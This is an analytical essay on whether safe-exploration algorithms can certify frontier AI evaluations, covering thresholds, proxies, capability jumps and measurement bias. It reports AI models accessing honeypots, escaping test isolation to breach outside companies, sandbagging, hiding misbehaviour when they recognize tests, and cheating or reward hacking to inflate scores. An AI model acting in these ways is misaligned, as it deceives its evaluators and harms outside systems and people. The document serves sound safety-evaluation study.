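Under the Lipschitz condition alone, measurements at safe settings can prove that another setting is safe but never that it is unsafe, however many measurements there are. The Lipschitz constant allows the function to rise as well as fall, so with L = 1 and a value of 1.0 at setting 5, the value at setting 7 could be anything from −1.0 to 3.0. The highest value allowed at an untested setting is the value at a tested one plus L times the distance between them. If the tested value is at or above the limit, so is this sum, which means that the untested setting could also be safe. SafeOpt could therefore certify that an AI model has not yet crossed the safety limit, but could not show that another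 model has.

How much this matters depends on whether capability and harm are separate functions, as performance and safety are in SafeOpt-MC. If the input is the test conditions, and good isolation keeps harm low even for a very capable model, evaluators can explore both sides of the capability threshold while staying below the limit on harm, like the boat in the lake. OpenAI did something similar with Astra, and the evaluators observed the dangerous capability directly. In tests led by experts, the model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

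If the input is the next model, the safety limit may be close to the capability threshold, because merely training a model beyond that threshold may be hazardous. A developer who followed SafeOpt strictly would stop before building the first Critical model, and so would not learn exactly where Critical begins. OpenAI learned by building Astra that the model was above the threshold.

A stronger assumption lets a safe algorithm get close to the crossing point from one side. In *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, Losalka and Scarlett (2022) assume that harm never falls as one input, s, rises, and that s = 0 is safe whatever the other inputs are. In a drug trial, s is the dose, the other inputs are the patient's characteristics, and the function is toxicity, which has to stay at or below a limit.

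For each type of patient, the M-SafeUCB algorithm finds the highest dose whose upper confidence bound on toxicity just meets the limit. Among these doses, it tries the one with the most uncertain toxicity. As results come in, the confidence intervals narrow and the permitted doses rise. If even a dose of zero has an upper bound above the limit, the algorithm uses zero, which is assumed to be safe. Every type of patient has its own safe starting point, so an unsafe gap can't cut the algorithm off from a safe region, as it can with SafeOpt.

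With high probability, M-SafeUCB tests only safe doses and finds the safe boundary to within a chosen tolerance, measured in toxicity rather than dose. With a limit of 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, the algorithm may stop at a dose where toxicity is 0.9. If toxicity rises very slowly from there, the dose at which it reaches 1 could be much higher.

In an AI test, the dose might be the number of outside websites a model can reach, and the other inputs might describe the task. More access would usually mean at least as much potential for harm. But some conditions, such as switching off a safeguard, have no intermediate doses, and the theory requires a continuous function. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) likewise restricts Gaussian processes in level-set estimation to functions that are at least continuous.

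Harm may also not rise steadily with access. A model without the tools to solve its task honestly might look for a way around its restrictions. OpenAI set models the hardest tasks from a cybersecurity evaluation and planted honeypots, tempting targets that a model should leave alone. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to access the honeypots in 56% of tests, though this figure alone does not show that the difficulty of the tasks was the cause. Before relying on M-SafeUCB, evaluators would have to check that tighter restrictions lower the risk.

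### Thresholds in words and in numbers

SafeOpt requires a numerical limit h, but developers' published policies contain few numbers. In December 2025, METR found capability thresholds in nine of twelve developers' policies, most of them defined in words. The table gives five of these definitions as they stood then, before later revisions. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

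| Threshold | What the model must be able to do | What evaluators have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use such a weapon | How much help is significant |
| OpenAI, High (biological and chemical) | Give novices meaningful help with known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | How much help is meaningful, and what novices could do in 2021 |
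| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to add to the expected harm at a severe scale | How likely and how bad the attacks would be |
| Microsoft, Critical (CBRN) | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a known one much easier for someone with little skill | How much easier is enough |
| Meta, critical risk | Uniquely enable someone to carry out a threat scenario that could end in catastrophe | What attackers could achieve without the model |

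Microsoft defends its use of words by pointing out that they can apply to different models and situations while the understanding of the risks is still developing. The developers xAI and Magic rely much more on numerical benchmark scores. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached.

Some of the verbal definitions, such as OpenAI's threshold for help to novices, could become numbers. Evaluators could ask one group of novices to attempt a harmless stand-in task with the model and another to attempt it without, and set the limit at a difference of 10 percentage points in their success rates. With 50 people in each group and success rates of 30% and 20%, the measured difference would be exactly 10 points, but a range of two standard errors on either side would run from −7 to 27. Narrowing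 that to 5 points either way would take about 600 people per group. A measurement precise enough to certify a near-threshold model would therefore be expensive, and someone would still have to justify the choice of 10 points.

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber capability if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention. The second is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. The definition does not specify how many systems count as "many" or how well defended a system must be to count as "hardened".

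On 7 August 2026, after a few days of evaluations and expert assessments, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" this level in Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stressed that the finding was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model. The statement resembles a confidence interval that straddles a threshold. Like a safe exploration algorithm, OpenAI treated the model as if it might be above the threshold until further evidence showed otherwise.

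On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as its first model at the Critical level after weighing several results together. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The expert-led attacks on the browser and operating system followed.

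This may well have been a sound judgement, but a committee's conclusion is not a quantity that an algorithm can compare with h. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on an earlier revision, called the High threshold for cyber capability vague and said Critical sounded extremely high. The limit also changes over time. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* had reduced the scale to High and Critical, so there was no higher level left once Astra had reached Critical. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the document because models were approaching or reaching its highest thresholds. It is reasonable to revise a policy in light of experience, but a certificate issued under one limit does not carry over to a stricter one.

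None of these thresholds limits how much harm a test may cause, and safe exploration needs such a limit. The closest provision in OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during the development of a Critical model, and what counts as sufficient is again a matter of judgement. A numerical limit might allow at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that the model breaks out of its environment during a test run. A thousand independent runs at that limit would still have about a 10% chance of at least one breakout.

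### A score is not the harm it stands for

Benchmark scores can avoid the problem of vague wording, because an algorithm can compare a score with a numerical limit. But a score is only a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for harm. The damage from a cyberattack depends on more than a model's skill in an exploit test, including factors such as whether the skill works on other software, whether anyone uses it maliciously and whether the defenders respond in time.

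Barnett and Thiergart explain the first gap with the example of a model that correctly answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions. Evaluators can predict a similar score on other questions from the same set, but real attacks do not come from that set, and an attacker may find an approach the evaluators never thought to test. A score shows only the minimum skill the model has, so a low score does not rule out skill that a different way of using the model might bring out.

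A safety certificate requires the opposite, because it rests on the worst plausible value, which for a dangerous skill is an upper bound. If a model failed all 20 tasks in a test, its true success rate on similar tasks could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. More failures on similar tasks would lower that figure, but they would not show what the model could do on different tasks or with better tools.

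Suppose the proxy p never differs from the true safety quantity s by more than e. To certify that s is at least the limit h, the algorithm has to show that p is at least h + e. If h = 1 and the lower bound on p is 1.3, the certificate is valid only if e is 0.3 or less. Further measurements of the proxy narrow the interval around p but don't show how large e is. To learn that, someone would have to observe the real harm alongside the score, including in cases close to the limit, where observing it is dangerous.

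Berkenkamp and colleagues found the gap in their drone's tracking score through a crash, and could then add a second limit. A developer whose proxy left out a route to severe harm might also find the gap through an accident, but one that did much more harm.

Measuring the harm from tests directly has a different drawback, because a count of breakouts is zero in every successful test and so gives no sign that the safety limit is near. Evaluators would need a measure that worsens gradually before anything serious happens. One candidate is the share of honeypots that a model tries to access. In OpenAI's tests, this share fell from 56% for GPT-5.6 Sol to zero for Astra, which is useful for comparing the two models. But it is still a proxy, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that a honeypot can expose bad behaviour but cannot provide robust evidence of good behaviour, since a capable model may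 recognize the trap.

### What could count as a safe start

SafeOpt also needs a seed set of settings that are truly safe, with some margin to spare.

If the input is the next model, earlier models are the natural seeds. Many people have used them for months or years under real conditions, sometimes with bad intentions, and no test can imitate that. If they caused no severe harm, this is evidence that similar models would not either. Current practice already resembles the growth of a safe set in one respect. Barnett and Thiergart describe a scheme in which each evaluation is supposed to clear a range of further scaling, and the next is done before that range runs out. They consider its assumptions unjustified, because a dangerous capability might appear without warning.

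The absence of severe harm so far doesn't prove that an earlier model is safe, because perhaps nobody capable of a serious attack has tried to use it for one. Its abilities can also grow as people find better ways to use it, so a seed that was safe last year may be closer to the safety limit today.

A model's good record also comes from use with its safeguards on. If an evaluation switches them off to see what the model can do, the seed is no longer the model that people have used. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, was below OpenAI's Critical threshold and already in use, but its 56% rate in the honeypot tests came from runs without the production safeguards, and OpenAI says the figure does not describe normal use.

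If the inputs are the test conditions, fully isolated tests are the natural seeds. The argument that they are safe need not depend on the model's intentions or skill, because the model cannot attack anything outside the test environment if no signal can leave it. Isolation would correspond to the dose of zero in Losalka and Scarlett, which is safe for every task.

The assumption that the test environment is a safe start is a claim about engineering, and it can be false. The break-ins that Reuters reported happened during tests that should have kept the models away from other companies' systems. A more capable model is also better at finding gaps in the isolation, so an environment that contained one model may not contain the next. After its own incident, OpenAI began to design its network controls so that a single compromised component would not by itself give unauthorized access to the internet.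 This makes the safe start more credible, but if the same model can exploit several barriers in the same way, the chance that they all fail can't be calculated by simply multiplying their individual chances of failure.

Isolation also prevents only some kinds of harm. It does not prevent damage during the training that produced the model, and a person who reads the model's answers can still use or share dangerous knowledge outside the test. Stricter isolation may also make a test less informative about the conditions that matter, because a model that behaves well without a network has had no opportunity to misuse one. To certify that a test with limited access is safe, evaluators would need to know how much the risk can rise when they open the first connection, and they cannot learn this from isolated tests alone.

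## Does dangerous capability change smoothly enough to extrapolate?

SafeOpt's distance rule is only as reliable as the Lipschitz constant L the user supplies. In the earlier example with settings 0 to 7, the safety limit was 0, L was 1, and the values fell gently from 3.0 at setting 0 to −0.3 at setting 7. Now suppose the value at setting 4 is −1 instead of 1.6, and the other values stay the same.

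The algorithm begins as before, because nothing has changed at settings 0, 1 and 2. Its measurements again raise the lower bound at setting 2 to 2.0. Setting 4 is two units away, so the entry rule gives 2.0 − 2 × 1 = 0, which just meets the limit. The algorithm therefore adds setting 4 to the safe set, and when it queries that setting, it violates the limit.

The assumption that L = 1 was false, although the seed was safe, the measurements were accurate, and the interval at setting 2 contained the true value. The function falls by 3.0 between settings 3 and 4, so L must be at least 3. But with L = 3, SafeOpt would never leave the seed, because a lower bound of 2.6 at setting 0 is too low to certify a setting one unit away.

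Dropping L and certifying settings from the Gaussian process alone would not help. Its intervals depend only on the measurements and the kernel, so the same queries would give identical intervals in both versions of the example. A method that used those intervals to certify setting 4 when its value was 1.6 would also certify it when its value was −1.

If the settings are successive AI models, a drop like this corresponds to a sudden gain in dangerous capability, which tests of the earlier models might not reveal.

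### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, Wei and colleagues drew attention to abilities that appeared suddenly as language models grew. They called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", a definition quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025). On tasks that test these abilities, models do no better than chance up to a certain size and then improve rapidly. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) lists multi-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian as examples. Ganguli and colleagues warned, also in 2022, that dangerous capabilities might appear just as suddenly. Wei and colleagues noted, however, that many abilities improve smoothly with size and that some never rise above chance.

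Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit number and gets credit only if every digit is right. If its chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, its score rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), smoother measures, such as the probability the model assigns to each correct piece of the answer, improve steadily and predictably with scale.

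Recent work has not settled whether capabilities change smoothly enough to extrapolate. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* reports results consistent with abrupt transitions, but it tested too limited a range of models to support a firm conclusion. Part of the disagreement is over what "emergent" means. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that some researchers call an ability emergent simply because nobody trained the model to have it. Such an ability does not violate a Lipschitz bound if it grows slowly.

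Both sides can also be right about the same model, because its performance on a task may jump while its underlying predictions improve smoothly. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also draws this distinction. For safe exploration, it matters which of the two the harm depends on. An exploit that is 95% correct usually does nothing. If harm requires complete success, the safety quantity jumps along with the all-or-nothing score. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument may make such a jump easier to predict, but it does not make it smaller.

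### A chain of 32 steps

A smooth improvement in skill can produce an abrupt increase in danger. Suppose an attack has 32 independent steps, a model completes each one with probability p, and the first failure ends the attempt. The chance of completing the whole attack is then p³².

| Chance of completing each step | Average number of steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 | Rise in that chance per 0.01 rise in p |
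|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.7 | 3% | 1.2 points |
| 0.95 | 15.3 | 19% | 6.5 points |
| 0.99 | 27.2 | 72% | 23.4 points |

This function has no sudden break. Its slope is 32p³¹, which never exceeds 32, so L = 32 is a valid Lipschitz constant and SafeOpt's guarantee applies. But this constant permits only small steps. Suppose evaluators have a model with p = 0.90 and can accept a completion rate of up to 23%, which leaves a margin of about 0.2. Dividing the margin by 32 gives the largest change in p that SafeOpt can certify as safe, about 0.006. The completion rate does not reach 23% until p is about 0.955, so p could safely rise about nine times as far.

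Using a smaller constant estimated only from safe measurements would be dangerous. The slope at p = 0.90 is only 1.2, and an evaluator who took this as the maximum slope would certify every value of p up to 1 as safe, even though the model completes the attack every time at p = 1.

If the evaluators knew the formula, they could do much better by measuring p, which needs no complete attacks, and calculating the completion rate from it. If the true p were 0.90, about 120 attempted steps would be enough to put the estimate two standard errors below 0.955. A smooth underlying score is therefore useful when someone knows exactly how harm depends on it.

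However, the formula holds only if the steps are equally hard and independent and the model gets one try at each. Suppose the model may retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success. At p = 0.90, its chance of completing a step rises to 1 − 0.1² = 0.99, and its chance of completing the attack rises from 3% to 72%, even though the model itself has not changed.

### Results from simulated networks

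The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has built an attack simulation of the same length. In "The Last Ones", a model starts with access to a simulated company network and has to take it over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. Anthropic's next model in the comparison, Mythos Preview, averaged 22 and was the first model to complete all 32.

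AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of Mythos Preview then finished twice as often. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did slightly better than Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Model | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
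| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | not given | 6 of 10 |

Someone who tracked only complete attacks would have had no warning before Mythos Preview, but the average number of steps completed showed that Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway through. This supports Schaeffer and colleagues' argument, because an apparently sudden improvement looked gradual once partial progress was counted. But the harm from a network takeover comes mostly from completing it, so the average is useful only as an early warning.

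Ten runs also leave a lot of uncertainty. Opus 4.6 had no successes in ten, but its true completion rate could have been as high as 26%. Three successes in ten are compatible with a rate as low as 7%, so the difference between these two models could be small. Such figures can also change easily from one report to the next. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gave 2 completions in 10, and AISI's later post gives 3.

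The simple chain predicts more completions than AISI observed. It gives a completion rate of about 22% for an average of 16 steps and about 46% for an average of 22. A few steps may be much harder than the rest and stop most runs, but with so few runs the shortfall could also be chance. If hard steps are the cause, an evaluator cannot estimate the danger from average reliability, and an AI model that learns to pass one bottleneck could improve suddenly.

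Zero Energy, AISI's next range, gives stronger evidence of a jump. It is a better defended simulated network with no deliberately planted attack route. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every run. Its successor GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had placed at its Critical level, succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). Eleven successes out of 11 imply a true rate of at least 76%, so luck in a small sample cannot explain GPT-6 Astra's result.

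AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The prediction was wrong even though AISI had tested several generations of models and knew the test in detail, which is a reason to doubt any safety certificate based on a forecast.

The result is limited evidence of an abrupt change in ability. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several of AISI's caveats, including a router error that let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Without that error, the newer models might have solved only some of their runs, which would have made the change look more gradual.

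Other tests of the same two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, show a more gradual change. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests the hacking skills of AI models, reports success rates on attacks against real software and hardware. The rates rose from 14% to 63% on challenges labelled easy, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top tier. The same change of model can therefore look like a leap from nothing to near certainty, a doubling, or no progress at all, depending on the task an evaluator picks.

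An all-or-nothing score can also hide progress. Both Astra models completed Zero Energy every time, but the median successful run cost $429 and took 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra, compared with $168 and 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra. A lower price matters if the harm depends on how many attackers can afford to try.

### What is the distance between two models?

A Lipschitz constant can only be defined relative to a measure of distance between settings. For a drone, this distance is the difference between two pairs of controller gains. As part of their first assumption, Fiedler and colleagues require the set of inputs to have a metric, a measure of distance that is zero only between a setting and itself. For AI models, the obvious measures do not meet this condition.

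| Distance measured by | Can evaluators know it before training? | What can change while it stays at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Yes, approximately | Training methods, data, tools, length of test runs |
| Difference in a capability index | No, because tests supply the index | Skills that the index gives little weight, tools, length of test runs |
| Time between releases | Yes, if the schedule holds | Everything that differs between models released together |
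| A list of all known differences | In part | Anything missing from the list |

If the distance between two models is zero but their capabilities differ, the Lipschitz assumption fails. Choosing a larger, more cautious Lipschitz constant L cannot fix this, because L × 0 is always 0.

Training compute has this problem because developers keep finding better ways to use it. Barnett and Thiergart note that a better algorithm could produce a dangerous capability with no increase in total compute. Some safety policies therefore use "effective compute", which also counts improvements in algorithms. Effective compute is a better measure, but a developer has to estimate how much ordinary compute a new method is worth, and usually learns this by training a model with the method.

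Even a fixed model can become more capable. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from 2024, when GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the flaws in one category of a standard test. Other researchers then built new scaffolding, which is software that gives a model tools and organizes its work. With it, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly. Any distance based on the model alone would be zero between the two setups, although success rose by 66 percentage points even without repeated attempts.

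More recent models improve in a similar way when they get more time. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks covering software, mathematics, medicine and hacking. They let the models read and write 10 to 1,000 times as much text per attempt as usual, and try again after a wrong answer. Scores rose substantially on several benchmarks, including the hacking ones. With large text budgets, newer models generally scored higher than older ones, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. A test with a small budget may therefore miss a growing part of what new models can do.

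A model's name doesn't reliably indicate its capability either. The two versions of Mythos Preview that completed 3 and 6 of ten attacks had the same name, and AISI concluded from them that notable jumps in capability do not always require a new release. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, attributes part of a public argument to opposing sides citing results from different versions. An early version of Mythos Preview was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, while the April version was much stronger.

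A capability index avoids some of these difficulties, since it directly measures what models can do. But a developer learns the next model's index only after training that model. The index also depends on which skills it includes. Two models with equal scores for general ability could differ greatly in hacking skill.

The remaining option is to list every relevant input, including compute, data, training method, tools and length of test runs, and add up the differences, weighting each one by how much it could change the capability. This is easiest for inputs that evaluators can vary in small amounts, such as the token budget (the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt). A model that has solved a task within one budget has also solved it within any larger one. Evaluators could raise the budget in steps and check the results each time.

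A new training method or scaffold has no intermediate version to test, so certifying it in advance requires a weight that covers the largest gain it could bring. If a new scaffold could add 66 points on the first attempt, as GPT-4 Turbo's did, and the margin is 20 points, no result with the old scaffold could certify the new one. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that evaluators may be able to track such inputs if developers have to report them honestly. Even a complete list of inputs would not show how much each could raise capability.

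### How regular is the record?

Averages over many tasks offer the best support for extrapolation. AISI measures the length of a hacking task by how long it takes a human expert, then estimates the length at which models succeed 80% of the time. In February 2026 it found that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. When any single model was left out, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI derived a similar figure, 4.2 months, from METR's results on software tasks.

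Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and found a roughly linear trend from early 2025. Even Mythos Preview, a clear outlier, was only about seven months ahead of the trend. Some successive models are also close in capability. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports gains of 5 to 9 percentage points over GPT-6 Astra on three tests of professional and scientific work. Testing during training makes the steps smaller still, and the method and data can stay the same between tests. If each step adds only a few points, a moderate margin could be enough.

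A trend gives only a best guess, which is not enough to certify safety. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview is 3 to 13 months ahead of the trend (90% interval). A developer who relied on the trend would have needed a safety margin that covered perhaps a year of ordinary progress in one step, on top of the progress it expected.

The estimated trend has been unstable. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months, which implies that tasks would become 2.8 times as long within a year. Its February estimate of 4.7 months implies 5.9 times as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI did not know whether the two models were an exception or the start of faster growth, partly because they completed nearly all of its longest tasks, which left little room for measurement. An L based on the November figures would have been out of date within months.

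Averaging can also make progress look smooth when it isn't smooth on any single task. If the success rate on each of 100 tasks jumps from 0% to 100% at a different level of training, and those levels are evenly spaced, the average score rises one point at a time and looks almost perfectly smooth. The one capability that matters can therefore change suddenly while the average rises steadily.

Whether this is a problem depends on the harm. After release, many people use a model against many targets, so the total damage is also a kind of average and may grow fairly steadily. During a test, one model faces one set of barriers, and harm depends on whether it can get through them. That is more like Zero Energy than like an index of fifteen benchmarks. Evidence that averages change smoothly therefore gives the least support when it is used to certify an individual test.

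Safety policies often use precursors, which are easier skills that should appear before the dangerous one, as warning signs. In the 32-step chain, if p rises from 0.90 to 0.95, the chance of completing the first 16 steps goes from 19% to 44%, while the chance of completing all 32 is still only 19%. A test of the shorter chain would give useful warning if evaluators ran it often enough.

Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can rely on this gap between the precursor and the dangerous skill. The same improvement could produce both at once, or a small increase in scale could take a model from few precursors to all of them. In Bova and colleagues' mathematical model of testing, uncertainty about how capabilities develop is one of two main reasons that evaluators underestimate danger or notice a crossed threshold late, along with competition between developers.

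On balance, the record justifies using trends to decide when to test and how much protection to prepare. But it does not provide a reliable value of L for a specific dangerous capability, especially when the next model uses a new training method or gets better tools.

### What data would decide the question

The most useful evidence would come from testing closely spaced versions of one model on the same complete tasks, with the same tools and token budget. If the success rate rose gradually across these versions, an apparent jump between releases would be a steep rise that evaluators had measured too rarely. If the rate jumped between neighbouring versions, more frequent testing would not have helped.

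Ten runs per version are too few. Evaluators would need about 42 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true success rate of 30% from one of 60% at the 5% significance level. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, that would cost around $7,000 per version, which a large developer can easily afford. The scores would also have to reflect the models' real ability, which they might not if a model deliberately underperformed.

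A second set of experiments would change one input at a time. Evaluators could hold the model fixed and vary the scaffold or the token budget, then hold these fixed and vary the training method. The largest effect of each input would give a first estimate of its weight in the distance between models. With good isolation, evaluators could run these experiments even for dangerous skills.

Neither experiment can rule out a larger effect from a method that nobody has tried. To do that, evaluators would need a record of predictions, made in advance, of the most a capability could rise before the next test. To show with 95% confidence that such limits fail less than 5% of the time, they would need 59 independent predictions without a failure. Barnett and Thiergart observe that no such track record existed when they wrote, and that there may not be many generations of models before one becomes dangerous.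 Evaluators could quickly make 59 predictions by testing versions from the same training run, but those versions share a method and data, so successful predictions would be weak evidence once the developer changes either.

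## Would evaluators see a violation when it happened?

SafeOpt uses all earlier results to choose each query, so each query must return a reading before the next begins. The proof also assumes that a reading is the true value plus an error that averages zero, so that repeating a query brings the average closer to the true value. Tests of AI models can break both assumptions, because the readings may all be wrong in the same direction and evaluators may learn of a violation only months later, or never.

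### How repetition can strengthen a wrong result

Suppose the safety limit h is 1, and evaluators have mistakenly put test conditions with a true safety value of 0.6 in the seed set. Every run under those conditions is a violation. Each reading has random error with a standard deviation of 0.2, so the average of n readings has a standard error of 0.2/√n. The table compares unbiased readings with readings that have a constant bias of +0.5. Each interval extends two standard errors on either side of the expected average.

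| Readings | Standard error | Interval without bias | Interval with a bias of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 to 1.00 | 0.70 to 1.50 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.40 to 0.80 | 0.90 to 1.30 |
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.52 to 0.68 | 1.02 to 1.18 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.56 to 0.64 | 1.06 to 1.14 |

Four unbiased readings would expose the mistake, but four biased ones would leave the question open because the limit lies inside the interval. After 25 biased readings, the whole interval is above the limit, and the evaluators would very confidently conclude that the conditions are safe. The true value is then 12.5 standard errors below the centre of their interval. Further tests would make them more certain of this wrong answer, because repetition shrinks only the random part of the error.

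Evaluators can't detect a bias from their readings alone if it is the same at every setting. The bias cancels out when they compare two settings, so the slopes they measure are correct and consistent with the Lipschitz constant. To detect it, they would need a different kind of measurement that doesn't have the same bias.

An algorithm can allow for a bias in its measurements if the maximum size of the bias is known. LoSBO, the variant of SafeOpt that relies only on a maximum slope, subtracts the largest possible measurement error E from every reading. If the random part of the error never exceeded 0.4 and the bias never exceeded 0.5, the guarantee would still hold with an E of 0.9. But LoSBO would then need a reading above 1.9 to certify any new setting, so it could explore little. Evaluators of an AI model would also have to justify a limit on how far their tests can understate the danger.

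### Why the errors usually make a model look safer

Barnett and Thiergart stress that a test score shows only the minimum skill a model has. Weak elicitation, meaning too little effort to draw out a model's best performance, can hide skill but rarely create it. GPT-4 Turbo's original score of 5%, before other researchers built better scaffolding, was at least 66 points too low. Repeating the test would only have confirmed the low score.

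Sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by the model itself, is harder to correct for because the bias may grow with the danger. Suppose a model keeps its measured success rate on hacking tasks at or below 20%. The measurement is 5 points too low if the true rate is 25%, but 70 points too low if the true rate is 90%. During training, the scores would level off at 20% while the real skill kept rising, so evaluators would underestimate both the skill and how fast it was growing.

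In December 2025 AISI published a comparison of ten methods for detecting sandbagging. It used an auditing game, in which one group of researchers tries to discover what another has hidden in a model. Success in such a game is useful evidence about a method, but a model that learned to underperform on its own might do it differently from one that researchers trained to underperform.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that it is in a test. It mainly affects measurements of behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in half of the situations that it takes to be real, and never in those it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes a share a of the tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is

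0.5 × (1 − a).

In a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. In the formula, that increase would lower the measured rate from 49% to 40%. The training would seem to have made the model safer, although its behaviour outside tests would be unchanged. At 90% awareness, the measured rate would be only 5%.

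Researchers usually estimate awareness by counting the runs in which a model mentions the test in its written reasoning. The count misses any model that recognizes a test without mentioning it, so evaluators cannot recover the true rate by dividing by (1 − a). They also cannot assume that a model behaves differently whenever it recognizes a test.

Later work suggests that the problem has grown. In an experiment AISI described in April 2026, researchers placed an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in an isolated environment to find out what it could learn about its surroundings. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed part of AISI's research timeline. Because the agent was asked to look, the experiment doesn't show how often agents recognize a test unprompted.

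In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi concludes from Google's 217-page safety report that the model's evaluation awareness has become much higher. He finds evidence both for and against this awareness affecting the results.

A model can also make the opposite mistake and take a real system for a test. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, the models in all three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 wrongly assumed they were still in a simulation. A model's belief that it is being tested can therefore hide bad behaviour in one test and contribute to a violation in another.

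### One model with three measurements

Cheating, by contrast, makes a model look more capable than it is, because the model earns credit for tasks it did not solve. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours, or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust.

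The largest value is at least 24 times the smallest. If time horizons double about every four months, a factor of 24 corresponds to a year and a half of progress. If a policy set a threshold at 40 hours, the same model would fall below it under one scoring rule and above it under the other two.

More runs would narrow the interval around each value but would not settle which one to use. SafeOpt assumes that the true value f(x) exists before anyone measures it, but here the evaluators have to decide what f is. To measure skill at the tasks as METR designed them, they should count cheating as failure. To judge danger, they might want to know whether a model can reach a goal by any route, including an unintended one. But fooling a scoring program does not show that a model could have reached the goal in the real world.

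The difficulty extends beyond METR's tests. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking skill. Training can reinforce cheating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found some of its models had been rewarded in training for results they obtained by unintended methods. In those runs, the scoring program recorded a success for something other than the skill it was supposed to measure.

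### Who noticed the incidents of 2026

A violation outside the test environment may produce no measurement at all, whereas a bias distorts the measurement. In 2026, several organizations found that agents in their evaluations had acted against outside systems or people. The organizations took from days to months to find out.

| Incident | When it happened | When the testers found out | When the public learned of it |
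|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Anthropic's models breach three organizations | From April | 23–24 July | 30 July |
| An early version of Claude breaches outside systems | January | August | September |
| Agents in an AISI test target real people and organizations | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August |

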